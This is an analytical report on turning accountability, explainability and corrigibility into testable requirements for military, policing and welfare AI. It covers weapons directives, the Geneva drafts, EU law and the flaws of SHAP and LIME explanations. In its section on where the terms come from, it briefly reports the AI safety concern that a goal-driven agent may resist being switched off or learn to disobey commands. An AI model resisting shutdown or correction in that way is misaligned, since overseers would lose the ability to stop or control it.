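# Accountability, explainability and corrigibility as engineering requirements for AI in weapons, surveillance and public governance

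## What does it mean to make accountability, explainability and corrigibility engineering requirements?

Accountability, explainability and corrigibility are properties that governments, armed forces and standards bodies ask for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose outputs can kill someone, lead to an arrest or cut off an income. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must give reasons for a decision to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. A system is explainable if a particular person can get the reasons for its output in a form they can understand and use. It is corrigible if those entitled to stop, override or change it can do so without it working against them. Operating limits accompany these properties and state where, when, for how long, on what and how often a system may act.

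Making accountability, explainability and corrigibility engineering requirements means writing them into the specification that a builder must meet and a buyer can check, like a maximum weight or a braking distance. They may not all belong there, because accountability is a relation between people rather than a property of an object, like weight.

The demand comes up in weapons, surveillance and public administration. A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect something resembling a target, then dives into it and explodes. Some versions wait for an operator to approve the dive. The others are autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A live face-matching camera compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts a police officer when two faces are similar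 enough. A welfare office's software gives each claim a benefit-fraud score, which investigators use to decide which files to open first. The camera and the fraud score are decision-support systems, which recommend a suspect or a ruling and leave the formal decision to a person.

### How a trained model reaches a decision

AI systems in weapons, surveillance and public governance can all run on the same kind of component, a trained model. Software first turns the input (an infrared image, a face, a claimant's file) into a list of numbers, x. The model multiplies these by other numbers, its weights w, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats this over many layers to produce a single score, s = f(x; w). A separate line of code triggers the action if s ≥ t, where t is a threshold that a person picks. A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights, of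 which there may be many millions. It runs the model on examples with known answers, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The finished model follows whatever rule reduced the error, which may not be the rule its builders had in mind. One image classifier from 2017 identified horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on horse pictures, even though its answers looked right and its code never mentioned a tag.

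The threshold for declaring a match is an ordinary policy choice. Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera in a day, none of them on the watchlist, and the software wrongly matches one face in 1,000, so officers receive 20 false alerts. A stricter threshold might cut that to two, but the system would also miss more of the people the police are looking for.

### Where the terms come from

Much of the military vocabulary comes from the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a 2019 white paper from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" meant that technical experts should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. "Governable" meant that engineers should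 build systems that can detect and avoid unintended harm, and that a person or an automatic mechanism should be able to deactivate a deployed system that shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon formally adopted five principles in February 2020 (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*).

The Pentagon has since moved away from ethical language. Defense One (2026) noted that its AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention ethical use, and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement that the days of "equitable AI" are gone. But fielded systems must still be steerable and controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a presidential memorandum signed that June.

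"Corrigibility" comes from AI safety research, which adopted the word in the mid-2010s for a more specific worry, that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because the goal would then go unmet. A face matcher has no such reason, so an off switch may be enough for it. The Board discussed a similar worry in a footnote. It considered whether the Pentagon should design AI systems that people can disable completely, but decided against such strict wording because the military might already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point. It still called concern about systems that learn to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

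The words "those entitled" also make the definition of corrigibility hard to apply. Under the 2026 memorandum, the White House wants to ensure that no entity, commercial or otherwise, can disable or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. A supplier's remote off switch is a vulnerability rather than a safeguard if the supplier isn't entitled to use it.

### How the properties come apart

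A designer can supply any one of these properties without the others. People most often confuse a record with an explanation. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how an output arose, including the data, model version, settings and human actions behind it. A welfare office might log a claimant's file, the model version, the score of 0.83, the threshold of 0.80 and the name of the clerk who opened the investigation. An auditor could rerun the model and get 0.83 again, but the claimant would still not know what to dispute. Similarly, recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

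Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, put the two on one scale. They describe a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE, since published as IEEE 7001-2021, that grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences. For accident investigators, a robot reaches level 2 if it logs its sensor inputs, user commands and movements with a date and time. At level 3 it also logs its high-level decisions, in a standard format, and at level 4 it adds the reasons for them. The drafters argued over whether a system should supply an explanation at all where a plain log might do, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors that the log does not have. This concern is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output rather than merely sounding plausible.

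Explanations can also be missing for reasons unrelated to neural networks. The Defense Innovation Board cites a 2016 ruling against Idaho, which had allocated disability benefits with a formula it did not disclose to recipients. The formula may have involved only arithmetic. Outsiders who examined it found flawed data and statistical errors.

Understanding a system does not give anyone control over it. A pressure mine is about as explainable as a weapon can be. Weight closes a contact, which sets off the charge. But once someone has stepped on the mine, the person who laid it cannot stop it. The example is relevant because the most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon covers landmines, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, along with missile interceptors that have existed for decades. The definition depends on what the weapon does without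 human input, not on whether it uses AI.

Being able to control a system does not determine who is accountable for the harm it causes. Suppose an officer can switch off a face-matching camera at any moment, but it still leads to the arrest of the wrong woman. The officer acted on the alert, the police force kept the supplier's threshold, and the supplier had no say in the watchlist. Some cases like this may end in what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame.

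Engineers can therefore provide only part of accountability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) divides accountability into identifiable actors, ways of questioning them and the possibility of consequences, all of which depend on records. A builder can supply the records and make the software refuse to run until a named person has logged in. Courts, inspectors and commanding officers have to supply the rest. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took much the same view in 2022 when she advised the Pentagon that an "accountability" requirement should trigger a need for record keeping.

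Operating limits are the least demanding of these properties because they can work on a system that nobody understands. Restricting a munition to a ten-kilometre square and forty minutes of flight, for example, limits the harm a bad classifier can cause. The Board's members made a similar point when they cited the stock market's circuit breakers, which halt trading once prices hit a set level, and suggested caps on the type or amount of force a system may use.

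### From a principle to a requirement

Engineers have firm conventions for writing requirements. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for its own projects, reserves "shall" for requirements, "will" for facts and "should" for goals. Each statement is to express one thought, give values with tolerances, and specify what the builder must achieve but not how. The checklist also lists unverifiable words, including "adequate", "appropriate", "safe" and "robust". The 2019 principles are goals by this standard because they use "should", and two of them depend on the word "appropriate".

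Each "shall" statement then needs a measure, a pass mark and a way of checking it. NASA has its engineers enter every such statement in a table with the approach for verifying it. LSU's *L07.03 Writing Requirements* (2026), a course text on space systems, gives four methods, which are roughly test (measuring the product in operation), demonstration (watching it perform), analysis (calculating how it will behave) and inspection (looking it over). Terms with several meanings make verification harder. CSET objected to the Pentagon's term "reliable" because it combines safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to verify separately.

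Explainability can be made an engineering requirement with some effort. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared earlier definitions and concluded that an explanation is always for a given group, in a given context and with a given goal. They add that the information should be provably correct and should measurably help the person understand. This standard is hard to meet for trained models, because proving correctness requires an accurate description of how the system works, and trained networks usually lack one.

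Winfield and colleagues use a more modest test, which checks whether a robot has a particular function. A robot reaches level 3 for end users if it has a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?", and level 4 if it can also answer "what would you do if…?". An assessor can check either in minutes. The standard counts only honest information as transparent, but its levels, at least in the abbreviated form printed in the paper, include no procedure for measuring honesty.

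Good drafting cannot guarantee that an explainability requirement is correct. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, asked 20 software practitioners which qualities matter most in a written explainability requirement. Correctness came out near the top, but the researchers left it out of their ten-point guideline because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement captures what the user needs to know.

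### A worked example

The following case is invented. A defence ministry is buying a loitering munition that proposes targets and waits for approval. The draft contract reads: "The system's proposals shall be adequately explainable to the operator." No test could show that a product fails this. The ministry's engineers ask who the operator is (a soldier who has passed the standard course), how much time there is (20 seconds) and what the explanation is for (catching wrong proposals). They then write:

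1. The display shall outline, within 2 seconds of a proposal, the parts of the image that contributed most to the score.
2. Blanking out the outlined parts shall bring the score below the threshold in at least 95 per cent of 1,000 recorded proposals.
3. The display shall enable trained operators to reject at least 90 per cent of wrong proposals within 20 seconds each.
4. The display shall enable trained operators to approve at least 90 per cent of correct proposals within 20 seconds each.

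The second statement is a crude check on faithfulness. The fourth is needed because an operator who rejected everything would satisfy the third. For the test, 40 operators at a simulator judge 50 proposals each, 10 of them wrong. The operators must reject at least 360 of the 400 wrong proposals. A product that falls short of this standard could still pass by luck. If the true rejection rate were 88 per cent and the judgements were independent, it would pass about one time in eight.

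The contract is now enforceable, but its meaning has shifted slightly. "Adequately" now means 90 per cent, so a product passes even if operators let through 40 wrong targets out of 400. Someone in a procurement office chose that figure, and the choice is as much moral as technical. "Explainable" is now judged by how well operators perform. They may be spotting the errors from the raw video and ignoring the outlines, in which case the product meets the third statement without explaining anything. Testing a second group without the outlines would reveal this, but would require a larger trial. The test also covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to include, and operators in a simulator are not under fire. Tired or hurried operators may be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The explanation also serves only the operator,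 while an investigator who arrives a week later and the relatives of someone killed by mistake need different ones.

Winfield and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the system is right, from validation, which checks whether it is the right system. The four statements make verification possible. Validation is still needed to establish whether meeting them means the operator understands what he or she is approving, because a pass in the simulator does not show this.

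The vague word is worth keeping in the principle, but not in the contract. In 2016 the US delegation to the Geneva weapons talks defended "appropriate" levels of human judgement, arguing that no single standard fits every weapon because the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, how the operator interacts with it and how close civilians are. A flat 90 per cent pass mark would be the same beside a school as in an empty desert. The ministry could write separate pass marks for each setting, but only for settings it had foreseen. That is a good reason to keep the principle in force above the specification, so that a commander must still satisfy it after the product has passed. In the contract, the word would leave the builder free to decide what it means.

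Part of the original sentence was also never the builder's responsibility. Probasco makes this point about the Pentagon's demand that "relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding" of their AI systems, which she regards as mostly an issue of people, not technology. In the invented contract, the phrase "trained operators" is the part that concerns people. The ministry must decide what the course teaches and who may fly the munition without having passed it.

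## What do current rules ask designers to build?

Unlike the invented ministry, real buyers usually have existing rules to work from. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, and governments in Geneva spent the next three years drafting elements of an international instrument. The European Union regulates civilian uses, including policing, through its AI Act and its data protection laws. Canada and the United States have rules for their own federal agencies. These texts share many requirements, chiefly that a person can intervene and that there is a record of what happened. They offer less guidance on how to tell whether a given product complies.

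### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012. The January 2023 edition requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The US delegation had defended this wording in Geneva in 2016. A tester could do little with the wording alone.

A weapon must finish its engagements within a time frame and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its radio link, it must not attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

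The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and "explainable by relevant personnel". The word "by" means that a system counts as explainable if, say, an engineer in the programme office can explain it, even if the operator who approves a strike gets no explanation. The directive requires the operator's interface to be understandable, but not to give reasons for a proposal.

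Compliance requires testing and approval. The directive calls for rigorous verification and validation, and for realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the directive doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. Some categories are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent. In practice, a weapon passes when the officials approve it. Their approval doesn't measure how reliable the weapon is, but unlike a failure rate, it identifies people who can later be asked for their reasons.

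### The Geneva drafts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group worked from the "rolling text", a running draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

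The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes closest to an engineering document (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). To secure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", it lists measures that states should take. They include:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously;
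- ensuring that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- ensuring that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Other parts of the draft ask for realistic simulations in testing, understandable interfaces, training and steps against automation bias.

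Several of these measures could go into a contract almost unchanged. Engineers can enforce them with devices such as timers, geofences and counters. Testers can check them by flying the weapon to the edge of its permitted area, letting its time limit expire, or presenting one more target than it may attack. The draft sensibly gives no figures, since a torpedo and a small drone need different ones. But a state could therefore allow a thousand engagements over a month, as long as the people responsible can still "adequately" anticipate and control the effects.

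Inspectors can also test the measure on self-modification, at least in its simplest form. A builder can freeze the model's weights before launch, and an inspector can later compare them with the approved version. The word "significantly" makes it less clear whether a weapon may, for example, lower its own threshold in fog.

The measure on deactivation is weaker than it looks because its "and/or" allows weapons that nobody can recall. A loitering munition with no radio and a fuse that destroys it after forty minutes would satisfy the measure, although nobody could call it back before then. The fuse limits how long the munition operates but does not make it corrigible. Nearly all the measures also use "should", which marks a goal under NASA's convention. The draft reserves "must" for a few duties of states, such as ensuring individual accountability and having effective ways to investigate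 incidents.

### The argument over four words

An earlier draft had called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The December draft left out this wording. Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore it, arguing that human control over force is not meaningful without these characteristics. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly argued that an adequate understanding of a system's effects depends on them.

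The December wording has some merit because it requires what a commander needs, knowledge of what the weapon will do, and leaves the method to the builder. But people anticipate effects before an attack, so this requirement does not ensure traceability, which is mostly useful afterwards. The draft obliged states to investigate incidents but did not require weapons to leave evidence that investigators could use.

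The four words returned to the text in the summer. The rolling text of 5 June 2026 contained a clause of this kind, according to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine report on the talks. The July draft of the group's final report also had one, in paragraph 39(c), which the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued that the clause, together with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, would put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

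When the group met for its last session, from 31 August to 4 September, delegates disagreed over how much predictability and reliability to demand. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows Australia supporting a qualifier such as "adequately" before those terms. Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" reinstated because several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the clause required. According to 한겨레21, Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that it was not seeking that.

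Both sides of this exchange had a point, since a strict reader could fail every trained model under an unqualified requirement, while a lenient reader could pass nearly all of them under a qualified one. Australia's version was more useful because it stated a purpose. Under it, the system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep the weapon's effects within the law. A tester can check the first of these aims by comparing operators who have the explanation with operators who don't.

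Delegates also disagreed about what the words meant. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. The United Kingdom accepted that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning but pointed out that engineers use them widely. It explained that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The UK suggested that the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability, because the two concepts are so close. Peru wanted to keep both terms, and Mexico welcomed them as a foundation for human control and accountability.

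The British account of the word is right, but it does not justify the proposed cut, because a record is different from an explanation. A drafter who keeps only "explainable" loses the demand for a record, which is easier to test than an explanation. According to 한겨레21, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as understanding them under foreseeable conditions of use. An engineer could start work on the first definition immediately, but for the second, somebody still has to specify who must understand these things, and how well.

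### What the group adopted

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The magazine 한겨레21 found that none of the four words is in it. The chair's summary to the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties retains a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This wording does not by itself require any records. Mun A-young, who heads the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and followed the session in Geneva, told the magazine that the loss of these words weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

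한겨레21 lists several other clauses from the June text that did not survive:

- the limit on the number of autonomous engagements;
- the ban on use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects;
- the commitment not to make or stockpile weapons that cannot be used lawfully;
- the review of changes to existing weapons;
- the rule against weapons altering their own mission parameters.

What happened to the last item is less certain than the list suggests. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before adoption that it understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being". The text therefore probably still contained some rule about mission parameters when Türkiye spoke, perhaps in a weaker form.

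Some objections to the ban on unforeseeable effects were legal. Israel argued that the law of war requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already limited these weapons to lawful uses. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without anyone questioning it and merely reflected existing law. For designers, the clause added something to the general duty to obey the law, because it at least suggested measuring how far a weapon's behaviour departs from the forecast.

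The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Pakistan had earlier explained that judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, while control is the practical ability to start, stop or redirect an attack. Portugal, Pakistan and others who preferred the old order worried that if "human" no longer applied to "control", a machine might supply it. Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript). If control must be human, a software monitor that ends an attack would not count as control by itself; otherwise, it might.

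Paragraph 25 sets out which weapons the elements cover. As quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), it covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and no intervention by the operator. The chair stated for the record that the test is a system's capability, not its purpose or primary function. A loitering munition that normally waits for approval would therefore probably be covered if a software setting lets it attack without approval. Sari also notes that a component in a network of sensors and analysis software may be covered merely because it could feed a targeting cycle, and might then need a legal review as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for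 instance, a weather station that only supplies a missile battery with data.

The adopted elements are not yet binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations and that "must" only restates duties a state already has. At the CCW's review conference, treaty supporters wanted a mandate to turn them into a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It had told the preparatory meeting that states should decide what form human control takes.

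The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Two weeks earlier, the German Bundestag's research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) had judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition.

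The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Its August proposals show what a more testable text could contain. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This would exclude objects whose status can change within a day, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers only in the morning. An inspector could check a weapon's list of target types against this rule before launch, but that check would not show whether the classifier recognises a tank reliably.

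### European rules for police and public bodies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore excludes face-matching software used by an intelligence service but covers the same software used by police. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing, border control and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act divides these duties between providers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them.

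The logging duties are the most specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must show at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the match. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

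Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Deployers may not act on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this two-person rule in the settings where it would matter most, which are policing, migration, border control and asylum, if they consider it disproportionate there.

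Under Article 86, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This is less than an explanation of the model. For example, a welfare office could truthfully answer that a fraud score moved the claimant's file to the top of the pile and that an investigator then found undeclared income. That answer could be clear and meaningful even if nobody knew why the score was high.

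A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards were late, which left much of the specification missing. The Act mostly requires "appropriate" or "sufficient" levels and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A provider that follows their standards is presumed to comply.

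Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and laws that authorise such decisions, but people can usually still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A separate directive covers most police work on crime and sets its own limits on automated decisions.

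In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information about an automated decision, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

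The ruling is unusually useful to an engineer. "Actually applied" means that the explanation must match how the system reached its decision, and anyone with access to the model can check a claim about how different data would have changed the result by editing the entry and running the model again. For the claimant whose fraud score was 0.83, the office might report that one fewer change of address would have lowered the score to 0.78, below the threshold. However, the court did not settle which changes to report, and a truthful explanation about an address can leave out a more important one about income.

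### Canadian and American agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sets stricter requirements for higher-stakes systems. A department fills in a questionnaire about its project, called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system on one of four levels. Software may make the decision without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The department must also explain more as the level rises, from general information about common results at the lowest level to an explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service at the upper two.

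The thresholds between the levels are numerical, so an auditor can check whether a department applied the right rules. But the score is based on the department's own answers about how much harm a decision could do and how well the department has prepared for it. The score does not measure whether a refused applicant understands the explanation.

The main text for civilian agencies in the United States is M-25-21, a memorandum the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, defined as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and excludes national security systems. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the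 system or obtain a waiver. The memorandum's 2024 predecessor also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. The 2025 list omits this duty, and without notice people may not know they have anything to appeal.

### Which demands have a pass mark

A few of these requirements set a pass mark that an inspector could apply now. Others cannot be checked until someone else supplies a figure, and some have no agreed measure.

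| Demand | Source | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | AI Act, Article 26 | At least six months |
| Confirm a biometric match | AI Act, Article 14 | At least two people, separately |
| Have a person make the final decision | Canada's directive, upper two levels | Yes or no |
| Limit duration, area and engagements | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Only after a state or commander picks the figures |
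| Let a person halt the system | AI Act, Article 14 | A stop control exists, but the Act sets no maximum delay |
| Explain how different data would change the result | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Each claim is checkable, but not whether the right ones were chosen |
| Give operators an understandable interface | Directive 3000.09 | None |
| Make the output interpretable to the deployer | AI Act, Article 13 | None until standards supply one |
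| Allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09 | None |

The rules set firm figures only for time periods and numbers of people. When they cover what a person must understand about a trained model, they use words such as "adequately", "sufficiently" and "meaningful". A ministry can replace these words with figures in a contract, as the ministry in the invented example did. Otherwise, the builder finds out whether the product is good enough from the official who decides on its approval before use, or from a court after it has harmed someone.

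The numerical requirements are also easy to meet without achieving their purpose. Two officers can each confirm a false match, and a log can be kept for six months without anyone reading it. To find out whether the second officer adds anything, a regulator would have to plant false matches among the real ones and count how many get through. None of these texts requires such a test.

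## Can a model that scores or classifies explain its output truthfully?

A scoring or classification model outputs only a number or a label. Any explanation comes from a second program that probes the model, usually after the decision has been made. Engineers mostly use four kinds of explanation. Attribution methods such as SHAP divide the score among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original model on inputs similar to the case being explained. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have led to a different result.

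The rules on explanation rarely name a method, although the EU's Court of Justice came close when it suggested counterfactual explanations. Suppliers can therefore choose their method, and some are much more faithful than others. A claimant or an operator usually can't tell from an explanation how faithful it is.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP relies on a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing joint winnings among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the players and its score as the winnings. The credit for input i is

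φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when i is added to S. SHAP therefore adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score when i is added.

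Take an invented welfare office whose fraud model has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the claimant recently changed address, and whether another claimant uses the same bank account. With neither, the score is 0.10. A change of address alone gives 0.30, a shared account alone gives 0.20, and the two together give 0.70. The office investigates anyone who scores above 0.40. For a claimant with both, the calculation is:

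| Order of adding inputs | Credit to address | Credit to account |
|---|---|---|
| Address first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Account first | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The credits add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70. The office could truthfully tell the claimant that the address contributed 0.35 and the account 0.25, but this would hide the main reason for the investigation. Separately, the address adds 0.20 and the account adds 0.10, which would bring the score only to 0.40, and the office would not investigate. The other 0.30 arises only when the two occur together. SHAP splits it evenly between them, so the credits don't show the interaction.

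A different model that always adds 0.35 for a change of address and 0.25 for a shared account, whatever else is in the file, would produce the same letter. If the shared account turns out to be a clerical error, the first model's score falls to 0.30 and the investigation ends, but the second model's score falls only to 0.45 and the investigation continues. The claimant cannot tell from the credits which model the office uses.

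Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive credits with three desirable properties. The credits and a baseline add up to the score, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. These properties are good reasons to divide a score this way, but they don't guarantee that a list of separate credits describes the model well.

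Another problem is that few real inputs have an "absent" value, so a model that uses age must always be given an age. SHAP typically fills the gap with values from other people's files and averages the resulting scores, often assuming that the inputs are independent. The model may then score people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with forty years of pension contributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) examined this with the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of exactly known, weather-like equations, and warned that the filled-in combinations will typically be states the system never reaches.

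Engineers can instead fill the gap only with values that fit the rest of the file. But an input that the model does not use can then appear influential in the explanation because it is correlated with one that the model does use. For example, a fraud model that does not use nationality might appear to rely on it.

How gaps are filled is part of what researchers call the value function, and recent work treats it as a central weakness. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes uses, notes that faithfulness varies significantly with this choice and that some choices produce explanations that contradict established knowledge of the field. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that even when this choice is fixed, repeated runs can explain the same model and case differently if they draw different background files. Researchers also use sampling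 because exact values require so much computation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the exact method needs a value for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, which is over a million for a file with 20 entries.

More computing power would reduce the sampling noise but not the other problems. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact Shapley values can violate a consistency condition for redundant inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls SHAP scores "widely used (but flawed)" and surveys corrected versions built on a different value function. An office that sends out SHAP credits should at least record the value function, the background files and the random seed, because nobody will be able to reproduce the credits without them.

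### Imitating the model around one case

LIME dates from 2016, when Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining one prediction at a time with a local surrogate, a simple model that only has to be right near the case in question. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
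3. Run the original model on every copy and record its scores.
4. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original image, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight drops.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few patches, perhaps ten, to the recorded scores.

The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. For text, the program deletes words instead of patches. SHAP is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if the weights in the fourth step follow a particular formula.

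Unlike a bare list of credits, LIME can measure how badly its imitation fits the model. In the welfare example, a fit that weighted all four combinations equally would again give 0.35 to the address and 0.25 to the account. It would also miss all four true scores by 0.075, a sign that the model does more than add. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. They also noted that no choice of image patches could explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

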